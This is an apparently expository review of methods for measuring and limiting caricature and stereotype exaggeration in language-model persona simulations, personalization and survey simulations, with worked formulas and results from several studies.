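Systems that were better at recalling information weren't better at using it only when relevant. With GPT-4o mini, a system called MemOS scored 78% on a separate test of recalling and using facts from past conversations, compared with 49% for the simple search, but on *OP-Bench* MemOS scored 41.9 and the search 56.0. *OP-Bench* also tested filtering and compressing the retrieved memories before passing them to the model. This only partly reduced the overuse, and it often made the assistants worse at using personal information when a question called for it.

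## How can exaggeration be detected?

*OP-Bench* can detect when a model overuses memories because its designers know which questions call for them. But a forum comment or a life story has no correct version, and researchers rarely have a real text by the same person on the same subject to compare it with. They can instead compare a model's portrayals with other text from the same model.

### Comparing a model with itself

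Cheng and colleagues designed *CoMPosT* for open-ended text, and *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) calls it one of the first frameworks for evaluating caricature in simulations. Suppose the question is whether a model caricatures a nonbinary person who comments on how to read guitar music. The method needs three sets of 100 comments:

- The target comments come from a prompt that names both the persona and the topic.
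- The default-persona comments come from the same prompt with "a person" in place of "a nonbinary person".
- The default-topic comments come from a prompt that names the nonbinary person but no topic.

The first test is for individuation. A program converts the target and default-persona comments into embeddings, trains a classifier on 80% of them, and has it sort the remaining 20%. If the classifier does no better than guessing, which would be right half the time, the persona made no detectable difference and the portrayal can't be a caricature.

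The test for exaggeration looks for words that are significantly more common in the default-topic comments (about being nonbinary) or in the default-persona comments (about guitar music). It averages the embeddings for each set of words and subtracts the topic average from the persona average. The result is a "semantic axis", a direction that runs from talk about the topic to talk about the persona. The program measures how closely each comment's embedding points along this axis, averages the results for each set of comments, and rescales them:

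exaggeration = (target − default persona) / (default topic − default persona).

A score of 0 means the nonbinary commenter talks about guitar music as much as an unspecified person does, and a score of 1 means the comments resemble those the model writes for a nonbinary person when given no topic. If the three averages were 0.1 for the target, −0.2 for the default persona and 0.3 for the default topic, the score would be (0.1 + 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

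Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 in 2023, using 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific version. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and generally lowest for men and women. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics produced more than controversial ones. One simulated nonbinary commenter described learning to read guitar music as a way to transcend the limits of gender. The ranking of groups describes GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, but the method works on any model that writes text.

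The individuation test was less useful. When GPT-4 answered interview questions instead of writing forum comments, the classifier was more than 95% accurate for every persona. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the interview answers being less varied, which makes any two sets of answers easier to separate. High accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the sets differ greatly.

A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When asked for a woman's comment on no particular topic, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet its female personas scored low. The score measures how much the persona crowds out the topic, so it misses stereotypes that fit the topic. Male personas may also score low because the model's default "person" is already a man, which would mean the test is comparing men with men.

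The method's biggest gap is its lack of human text. A model's score of 0.6 would be a large exaggeration if real nonbinary people's comments on guitar music scored 0.1 on the same axis, but accurate if their comments also scored 0.6. Researchers could find out by collecting such comments and scoring them on the axis.

### Which words set a group apart?

The axis depends on a list of distinguishing words, and simple ways of making that list give poor results. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows this with speeches about abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. Subtracting one party's word frequencies from the other's put common words such as "to" and "the" at the top, because their frequencies vary most by chance. Dividing one party's odds of using a word by the other's put rare words at the top instead. Republicans' odds of using "baby" were 5.4 times those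 of Democrats, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high.

Their solution has two parts. They first add the same imaginary text to both sides, with every word at its usual frequency. This is a form of shrinkage, called an informative prior. They then divide the difference in log-odds by its standard error:

z = (log-odds in A − log-odds in B) / √[1/(count in A + prior count) + 1/(count in B + prior count)].

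The log-odds in the numerator also include the prior counts. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 words as Asian personas and 10,000 as white ones. "Heritage" appears 30 times in the first set and 10 times in the second, while "kimchi" appears three times in the first and never in the second. If the prior adds 20 to each count for "heritage" and 1 to each count for "kimchi", the counts become 50 and 30 for "heritage" and 4 and 1 for "kimchi". The z-scores are about 2.2 and 1.2, so only "heritage" passes, even though the raw ratio for "kimchi" was infinite.

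A high z-score means that a difference is reliable, but not that it is large or exaggerated. If the model wrote ten times as much text with the same word frequencies, and the prior stayed the same, the score for "heritage" would rise from 2.2 to about 9. Researchers can easily generate more text, so they can make almost any real difference between two sets of it statistically significant.

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied this test to 2,700 self-descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote as people of different races and genders. The method requires researchers to choose reference groups in advance, and the paper used white people and men. To count as distinctive of Asian women, a word had to distinguish their descriptions both from those of white people and from those of men. "Petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped" met this requirement. The distinctive words for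 Black women included "strength" and "resilience".

These words show how the models' portrayals differ from one another. The team also compared the portrayals with descriptions that Black and white Americans had written of themselves, counting words from published lists of stereotypes. The generated descriptions contained more of the listed words than the human ones, but the lists proved unreliable. GPT-3.5's white personas used more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because "tall" and "athletic" are on that list. The lists also miss words that seem flattering, such as "resilience", so a model could avoid every insult on them and still give most Black women the same life story.

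Some text measures may be too insensitive to detect stereotypes. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, had six models write about people such as a German who is always on time, one who isn't, and one with an unrelated trait. For Llama 3.1 8B, the texts averaged 3.00, 3.03 and 3.04 on a five-point scale of concreteness. The researchers conclude that the models describe everyone in a stereotyped way. But the measure may not work here, since a collection of stereotypes that people had posted about themselves scored 3.35, more concrete than any of the models' texts.

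### Adding human self-descriptions

In *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026, first released in 2025), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and collected 756 answers. They had excluded 15 other participants whose answers a detector classified as probably AI-written. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing 1,512 personas matched to the participants. Some prompts gave only the person's race, while others added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

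The team ran the log-odds test on both sets of text, with white people as the reference group. The models' distinctive words for Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", while those of real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science", "god" and "freedom". The comparison shows that the models stress ethnicity in a way the participants did not.

Part of the contrast may come from the prompts. The models read a sentence such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" before every question, but nobody mentioned race when asking the participants to describe themselves. Image researchers found a similar mismatch between prompts and captions. A fairer test would also include people who had just read a sentence about their own race.

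Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the texts differed in meaning. The personas' diversity score rose from 1.62 with race alone to 1.71 with a full profile, compared with 1.91 for people. A separate "novelty" score fell from 0.45 to 0.31, compared with 0.11 for people. They interpret high novelty as a sign that the models make racial groups too different from each other.

However, the novelty score is based on the difference between the average distance among texts in one group and the average distance among texts in the whole collection. It can rise because the groups move apart or because each group's texts become more alike, and it can't show which happened. With race-only prompts, novelty rose with every drop in diversity, from white personas (diversity 1.68, novelty 0.06) to American Indian personas (diversity 1.10, novelty 0.33).

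### Why one index is not enough for survey answers

The same problem affects η², the share of variation that group membership explains, on which Chen and colleagues base their stereotyping index. For two groups of equal size,

η² = gap² / (gap² + 4 × within-group standard deviation²).

With a gap of 0.5 and a within-group standard deviation of 1, η² is about 6%. Doubling the gap raises it to 20%. Keeping the original gap and cutting the standard deviation to 0.25 raises it to 50%. In this last case the model has the right gap, so trying to correct it by moving the groups together would introduce a new error.

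To see how the two faults combine, divide η² by 1 − η², which gives the variance between groups relative to the variance within them. Call this the variance ratio, and call the model's within-group standard deviation divided by the real one the spread ratio. Then

model's variance ratio / real variance ratio = (gap inflation / spread ratio)².

Politics explained 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks and up to 67% of the simulated variation, so the left-hand side of the formula is about 133, and its square root is 11.5. With more than two groups, the gap in the formula is the standard deviation of the group averages. The model could have produced this result by placing the political groups 11.5 times too far apart while keeping the spread within each group accurate, or by placing them less than four times too far apart and cutting the spread to a third.

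Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, report figures that make the split possible. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real people in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. They measured the variation explained by the profile both as a share of each source's own variation and relative to the human variation. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and are approximate because the figures pool all 15 questions.

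| | Explained by profile, share of own variation | Explained by profile, in units of human variation | Differences between profiles, relative to people | Spread among people with the same profile, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 19% | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 0.62 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.46 |

Both models exaggerate the differences between profiles and produce too narrow a spread. GPT-5-mini looks slightly worse by η² because its spread is narrower, but Gemini exaggerates the differences more. Spread and group structure can also differ in how much they are distorted, as in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), which reports that models compress the spread of well-being but largely preserve its link to social and economic position. Researchers should therefore report the gap and the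 spread separately, and use η² as a summary at most.

The way a researcher asks a model for answers can also raise η². If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, the real η² is 4%. A model that has learned these percentages but gives each person's most likely answer raises it to 100%.

Running the prompt again doesn't solve this if the model keeps giving the same answer. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people. Asking the model for the probability of every answer is better, but only if the researcher keeps the whole distribution. Averaging it into one expected answer per person would give everyone in the first group 0.6 and everyone in the second 0.4, so η² would again be 100%.

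### A sequence of tests

The following steps combine methods from several papers and are not an established protocol. They apply to a model that has answered questions as members of at least two groups.

The first step is to compare the model's answers with human answers it can't have seen, as Bafna and colleagues did in their Baltimore study. They scored averages, variances and group differences separately, and kept the sign of each difference, so a reversed gap counted as an error. The groups must also be large enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) requires at least 60 respondents for each combination of question and group. Even with 60 people in each group, the measured gap between two groups has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. This comparison can detect errors from any cause, but it doesn't identify the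 cause, and a good result on one subject may not carry over to another.

The next step is to calculate the gap inflation and the spread ratio for each question. Gap inflation shows whether the model puts groups too far apart, and the spread ratio shows whether it makes the members of a group too alike. Gap inflation is unstable when the real gap is close to zero, so the gaps themselves should be reported too. Its median can also mislead, because it may look about right when half the gaps are twice their real size and the other half are half their real size. For an individual such as the film fan, later viewing can serve as the new data. If the fan goes on watching 30% comedies, the average viewer watches 20%, and an assistant recommends 60%, the assistant has inflated the difference fourfold, from 10 percentage points to 40.

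Some of the measured gap between groups will be noise. A researcher can estimate how much by shuffling the group labels among the simulated people, recalculating the gap, and repeating this many times. If the original gap is no larger than the shuffled ones, it isn't evidence of a difference. Alexander and colleagues used the same idea to check human judgements. Their participants' choices made 70 of 306 cases stand out as higher or lower priorities for review, compared with 17 on average when the team shuffled the choices. For a system that writes verbal profiles, a researcher can split one population at random and ask the system what sets one half apart. Any difference it reports is accidental. Shuffling won't expose a consistent error in how a model represents a group, though, because that error produces a gap well above the noise.

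Researchers can test whether contrast causes the exaggeration by keeping the target the same and changing the reference group, as in the proposed experiment with a simulated Catholic. Real people's survey answers can also depend on what came before, so some human participants should read the same material. This test measures only the effect of contrast in the prompt, so it misses exaggeration that the model learned from its training text and repeats with any reference group.

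The last test compares a persona based on all the available data about someone with one based only on demographics. If the full version agrees more with the demographic version than with the real person, the model may be relying on the person's demographic group. As with the digital twins, some of this resemblance is normal, and a statistical model given the same data can show how much to expect.

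Removing details one at a time is a less reliable way to find out what a model relies on. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute, the next most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Even without the top three, the remaining attributes still explained about half of the variation that the full profile had explained. Attributes other than demographics can also dominate. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third among people. A test limited to race, age and gender would miss much of this over-determination.

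### Why realism ratings can mislead

Showing people simulated answers and asking whether they look realistic would be much easier. Cheng and colleagues advise against relying on this, citing psychological findings that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have little personal experience of. People with little experience of a group may therefore be the most confident that an exaggerated portrayal of it is realistic.

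In one scenario from the audit by Alexander and colleagues, every nonbinary persona chose to make their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Yet participants ranked this case 276th out of 306 in priority for review, and one wrote that it "actually seems believable". A developer who adjusted a model until its answers looked realistic to such judges could end up rewarding stereotypes the judges already held.

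Individual judgements were also inconsistent. On comparisons repeated to measure agreement, participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. But they did notice when a whole group made the same choice. They gave these cases higher priority, with the size of the gap and several other factors held constant, and many of their comments mentioned the uniformity. Human reviewers may therefore be more useful for finding groups with too little variety than for judging whether a familiar difference is the right size.

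## How can exaggeration be bounded?

A developer who finds that a model has exaggerated a group's difference from others can limit how strongly the system amplifies differences as it writes, or try to correct the model's picture of the group. The developer can use algebra to work out in advance how much exaggeration a limit allows, but can only test a correction by comparing the model's answers with real people's before and after making it.

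### What a cap on the contrast weight guarantees

Context Steering multiplies each option's probability by its likelihood ratio to the power λ, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

new share = original share × ratio^λ / Z.

The original share is the one the model gives with the user's sentence in the prompt and no amplification. If Z could fall well below 1, the division would inflate a trait further. For λ of 0 or more, it can't. The original share equals the reference share times the ratio, so

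Z = sum over all options of (reference share × ratio^(1+λ)).

This is a weighted average of ratio^(1+λ), with the reference shares as weights. With the same weights, the average of the ratio itself is exactly 1, because reference share times ratio gives back the original shares, which add up to 100%. Jensen's inequality says that when the power is 1 or more, the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. Z is therefore at least 1, and

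new share ≤ original share × ratio^λ.

For the trait that 17% of a group has, compared with 13% of people in general, the ratio is 1.31. At λ = 3, the cap is 17% × 1.31³, or about 38%. Dividing by Z, which is 1.10 here, gives the actual value of 35%.

The cap is much less useful for rare traits. If 1% of the group has a trait and 0.1% of everyone else does, the ratio is 10. At λ = 3, the cap is 1,000%, which sets no limit, and the exaggerated share is 91%. At λ = 0.5, the cap is 3.2%.

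The guarantee also applies to each word choice separately, and a reply contains many. If the user's sentence makes each of 20 words 1.3 times as probable, it makes the whole passage about 190 times as probable, so even λ = 1 could make that passage up to about 190 times as common.

Finally, the bound covers only the distortion that amplification adds. If a model already treats politics as the main reason people trust or distrust banks, it will still do so at λ = 0.

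### When amplification is justified

One way to score a model's picture of a person is to average the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the things the person did. Scores closer to zero are better. If the model's unamplified probabilities (λ = 0) are right, they have the best possible expected score, by Gibbs' inequality. Any other λ then makes the expected score worse, unless the context makes no difference to the probabilities. For the film fan whose films are 30% comedies, the expected score is −0.61 at λ = 0, −0.64 at λ = 1 and −0.92 at λ = 3.

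A positive λ can therefore help only a model that underuses the information it has about the person, such as one that was given the fan's history but behaves as if the share were 24%.

This suggests a rule for choosing λ. The developer holds back some of the person's choices or writing, so that the model never sees them in its prompt, and picks the λ that gives them the best score. The score has a single peak as λ varies, and at the peak

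average log ratio of the held-out choices = average log ratio of the model's choices.

The fitted λ makes the model's output as distinctive, on average, as the person is. If the unamplified output is already too distinctive, the fitted λ is negative. For example, a model that gives too much weight to the fan's history and suggests 45% comedies needs a λ of about −0.55 to get back to 30%. A developer who allowed only positive values could not correct this caricature.

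He et al. developed most of the method that the held-out rule needs. They inverted their formula to infer which λ, from −3 to 3, best explains a given statement, for example to measure how strongly it leans towards vegetarianism. They didn't use this to set λ for a user, so the rule is still a proposal, although it is provably optimal for the log score. In their tweet test, λ = −0.5 matched users' real writing most closely, so negative values may matter in practice.

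The rule needs a fair amount of data. Suppose the developer holds back ten films and the unamplified model gives 24% comedies. If two of the ten are comedies, one fewer than the expected three, the fitted λ is −1 and the model ignores the user's history. If four are, λ is 3.2 and the model caricatures the user. Fitting one λ for many users, or shrinking each user's λ towards 0, would be safer. No single value of λ can correct errors in both directions, as when a model exaggerates someone's taste for comedy and understates their taste for westerns.

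### Cutoffs, clipping and limits on divergence

At high λ, amplification can favour nearly impossible words, so a separate safeguard is needed. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the right next word was "1961", but contrasting a strong model with a weak one ranked "NetMessage" first. The strong model had given "NetMessage" a probability of only about three in a billion.

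Contrastive decoding, which favors words that a strong model rates as more probable than a weak model does, uses a plausibility cutoff. The cutoff keeps only words that the strong model rates at least a tenth as probable as its likeliest word. It also protects obvious words. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the contrast gives it almost no credit, but it is the only candidate that passes the cutoff. For coherence, human judges preferred the resulting text 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method. The test covered ordinary news, encyclopedia and story writing, with no user to personalize for.

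The cutoff prevents nonsense, but a caricature can be made entirely of plausible words. Two other methods limit the amplification itself. One is clipping, which replaces any likelihood ratio above a ceiling, say 2, with the ceiling, and any ratio below 1/2 with 1/2. Amplification can then change the odds between two options by a factor of at most 4^λ.

The other limit caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unamplified model. This divergence is the average, over the amplified model's output, of the log of the ratio of new to old probability. By Pinsker's inequality, no trait's share can move by more than √(divergence/2), so a cap of 0.02 keeps every share within 10 percentage points of its original value.

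*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) restates the standard result that the best way to raise a reward while penalizing divergence is to multiply each original probability by an exponential of its reward. If the reward is the log of the likelihood ratio, this is exactly the amplification formula. A divergence limit therefore uses the same formula, but lowers λ wherever the divergence would otherwise be too large.

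The table applies each limit to three traits at λ = 3, treating each trait as a single choice.

| Limit | Film fan's comedies (30%, reference 20%) | Moderate trait (17%, reference 13%) | Rare trait (1%, reference 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 35% | 91% |
| Plausibility cutoff of one tenth | 68% | 35% | 0% |
| Ratios clipped to between 1/2 and 2 | 68% | 35% | 8% |
| Divergence of at most 0.02 | 39% | 25% | 4% |

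The cutoff removes the rare trait altogether, which is also an error because 1% of the group really have it. Clipping controls the rare trait but leaves the film fan at 68%, because none of the fan's ratios is large enough to clip. Only the divergence limit restrains all three, but it has to be tighter per word in a longer reply because divergence adds up from word to word. To keep the 10-point guarantee for a trait of a 100-word reply, divergence can average only 0.0002 per word.

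The penalty in *CoSteer* measures how far a reply diverges from the one a stranger would get, so it limits accurate personalization as well as caricature. Its strength is adjustable, so it doesn't set a maximum divergence in advance. Clipping and a fixed ceiling have proven guarantees, but the personalization studies described so far don't measure how either affects real caricatures.

### Preferences that a user can read

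EXACT, a system by Yu and colleagues, describes a user's preferences with words from a fixed list of 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "empathetic", and uses no contrast weight. It learns from pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other. For each pair, it searches for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most increase the model's probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For a new request, EXACT finds the most similar past request and adds that request's three attributes to the prompt.

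A user can read and object to a description such as "formal, concise, principled", but not to a list of 512 numbers. Using each set of attributes only for similar requests may also stop a system from applying one preference everywhere. One user in the study got "formal, concise, principled" for some requests and a different set, including "emotion", for others.

On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, EXACT picked the reply a user preferred 66% to 67% of the time with three small open models. The same models scored 55% to 59% when they read the user's past choices directly, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second dataset, of summaries, EXACT had the best score with two of the three models. Each test used only ten users at a time, though Yu and colleagues repeated it with three sets of users. In the first dataset, each user typically had about 20 comparisons.

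Neither of the paper's theorems limits exaggeration. One shows that, under certain assumptions, the step-by-step search for attributes finds a set within a constant factor of the best possible. The other shows that keeping topics apart avoids an error that comes from averaging over them. The search could favour exaggeration, because it rewards attributes for separating the two replies and has no penalty for separating them too far. It also picks three attributes out of 42 from a single comparison, so chance could easily affect the choice. Neither "concise" in a prompt nor "likes comedy more than most" in a profile specifies a degree.

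### Warning the model about stereotypes

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy for a model that exaggerates without any added contrast. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts on the questions about where the American parties stand. In the awareness prompt, they explained that people overestimate traits that are more common in one group than in another. In the feedback prompt, they gave the model its first answer with the same explanation and asked for a revision. In the reasoning prompt, they just added "Please give reasons for your answer."

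Kappa (κ) measures the effect. It is calculated by taking the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's output and dividing that answer's likelihood ratio in the output by its real share among Republicans. The survey respondents' own positions gave a κ of 17.8.

| Model | No warning | Awareness | Reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
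| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

The reductions in κ look large for the four older models. The two newer models started below the human value. The prompts barely changed κ for Qwen2.5, and two of the three raised it for Llama 3.

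κ can fall even if the average answers for the two parties stay just as far apart. Each model answered 20 times per party, and κ is highest when the model gives one answer every time for Republicans and never for Democrats, so a warning that makes the answers more varied lowers κ. The results are therefore good evidence that prompts change the pattern of answers, but weaker evidence that they correct the gap.

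Other studies found prompts less effective. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports only minor shifts in systematic bias when the prompt changed but the persona profiles stayed the same. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) measured how much Llama 3.1 overused its persona in conversation. The overuse score was initially 0.917. It fell to 0.867 when the model reasoned step by step and to 0.913 when it revised its own replies. The paper's method, SCONPOS, lowered it to 0.743, and the replies shared slightly more wording with the reference replies than before. This suggests that reducing overuse doesn't always worsen personalization, though a score of 0.743 still indicates a lot of overuse.

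### Asking for probabilities

A developer can also ask the model for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch between simulated and real distributions on a scale where 0 means identical. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking for probabilities reduced the mismatch from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American survey and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the international one.

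The effect on stereotyping was inconsistent. Sonnet's median stereotyping index rose from +0.08 to +0.10 on the American survey and stayed at about +0.10 on the international one, where Llama 3.3 70B's fell from +0.14 to +0.05.

Some models also have trouble with the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unusable output for 40% of the international questions. If those count as wrong, its accuracy was 16%, compared with 17% when it gave single answers.

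### Training on real survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen set of examples. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on the World Values Survey. For each country and question, the training pushed the model's probabilities towards the shares of real people who gave each answer, so it did not reward the model for giving everyone the majority answer.

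Cao and colleagues scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 0.613 to 0.823. The trained model scored 0.881 on familiar questions in African countries it hadn't trained on, but only 0.783 when the questions were also new. On a different survey, training raised its score from 0.617 to 0.767 for one set of countries.

In a control test, the team replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, and the trained model still scored 0.786. So roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from learning how people answer in general, and the rest depended on naming the right country. All the models, trained or not, also made countries more alike than they are, so pulling groups closer together would be the wrong correction for them.

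Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did the same for 22 groups within the United States, using 3,229 questions. They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the response scale to match the real ones. On new questions, this distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 for the largest model, Llama 3 70B. Random samples of the same survey's respondents differ from the full results by about 0.031, so a lot of error remained.

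The training also made the model respond to the group in the prompt. Before training, Llama 2 7B's predictions for a given level of education were no closer to the answers of people at that level than to anyone else's. Afterwards, they roughly followed the real pattern, even for four levels of education that were not in the training data.

These distances set a loose limit on the error in the predicted gap between groups, because a predicted average can't be further from the real average than the distance between the two distributions. For Llama 2 7B, the distances for Republicans and Democrats add up to 0.37 before training and 0.20 after, so on average the predicted party gap can be wrong by at most those amounts. The figures don't show whether the predicted gap is too wide or too narrow.

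The main constraint is the amount of human data required. Suh and colleagues got 72% to 78% of the improvement from a quarter of their training set, but progress then slowed. They estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one model's distance down to 0.07, still more than double the 0.031. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes Distribution Shift Alignment, which may help because it trains directly on how answers shift from one group to another. It needed 53% to 69% less real data.

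Later studies disagree about whether fine-tuning restores variety:

- In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, four models trained on three opinion surveys all came within 10% of the right diversity after about 3,000 examples. With fewer examples, one small model got worse before it got better.
- *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found substantially more varied answers after training on only about 30 people from a behavioural experiment.
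- *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found the opposite in a study of 12 countries. Training on survey data made the loss of variety worse, and the best trained model kept only half the human spread.

The training method may explain part of the conflict. Two of the three methods in the 12-country study reward preferred answers, whereas both Cao and colleagues and Suh and colleagues trained their models to reproduce the whole distribution of answers. Training that rewards the best answer does little to make a model give the less common ones.

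### Correcting the answers afterwards

Researchers who have some human data can also correct the model's results without changing the model, a method called rectification. They simulate a large population, then estimate the model's average error by comparing simulated and real answers for a small sample.

Researchers can correct a model's exaggeration without knowing its cause by surveying some of the people the model simulates. Suppose a model puts two groups' average ratings of a policy at 35 and 65. The researchers survey 50 people in each group and find averages of 45 and 55, while the model's simulations of the same people average 36 and 64. The model is 9 points too low for the first group and 9 too high for the second, so the corrected group averages are 44 and 56. This reduces the gap between the groups from 30 points to 12, close to the 10-point gap in the survey.

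If the 50 people are a random sample of their group, this correction has no systematic error, whatever the model's faults, but it does have sampling error. If the model's error for one person typically varies by 20 points, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 4 points. The correction also fixes only the averages it targets, so the simulated individuals remain as uniform as before.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of human responses between fine-tuning and rectification, and got the best results by using most of them for rectification. But rectification needs real answers to every question from every group whose average it corrects, while a fine-tuned model can at least be tried on new questions.
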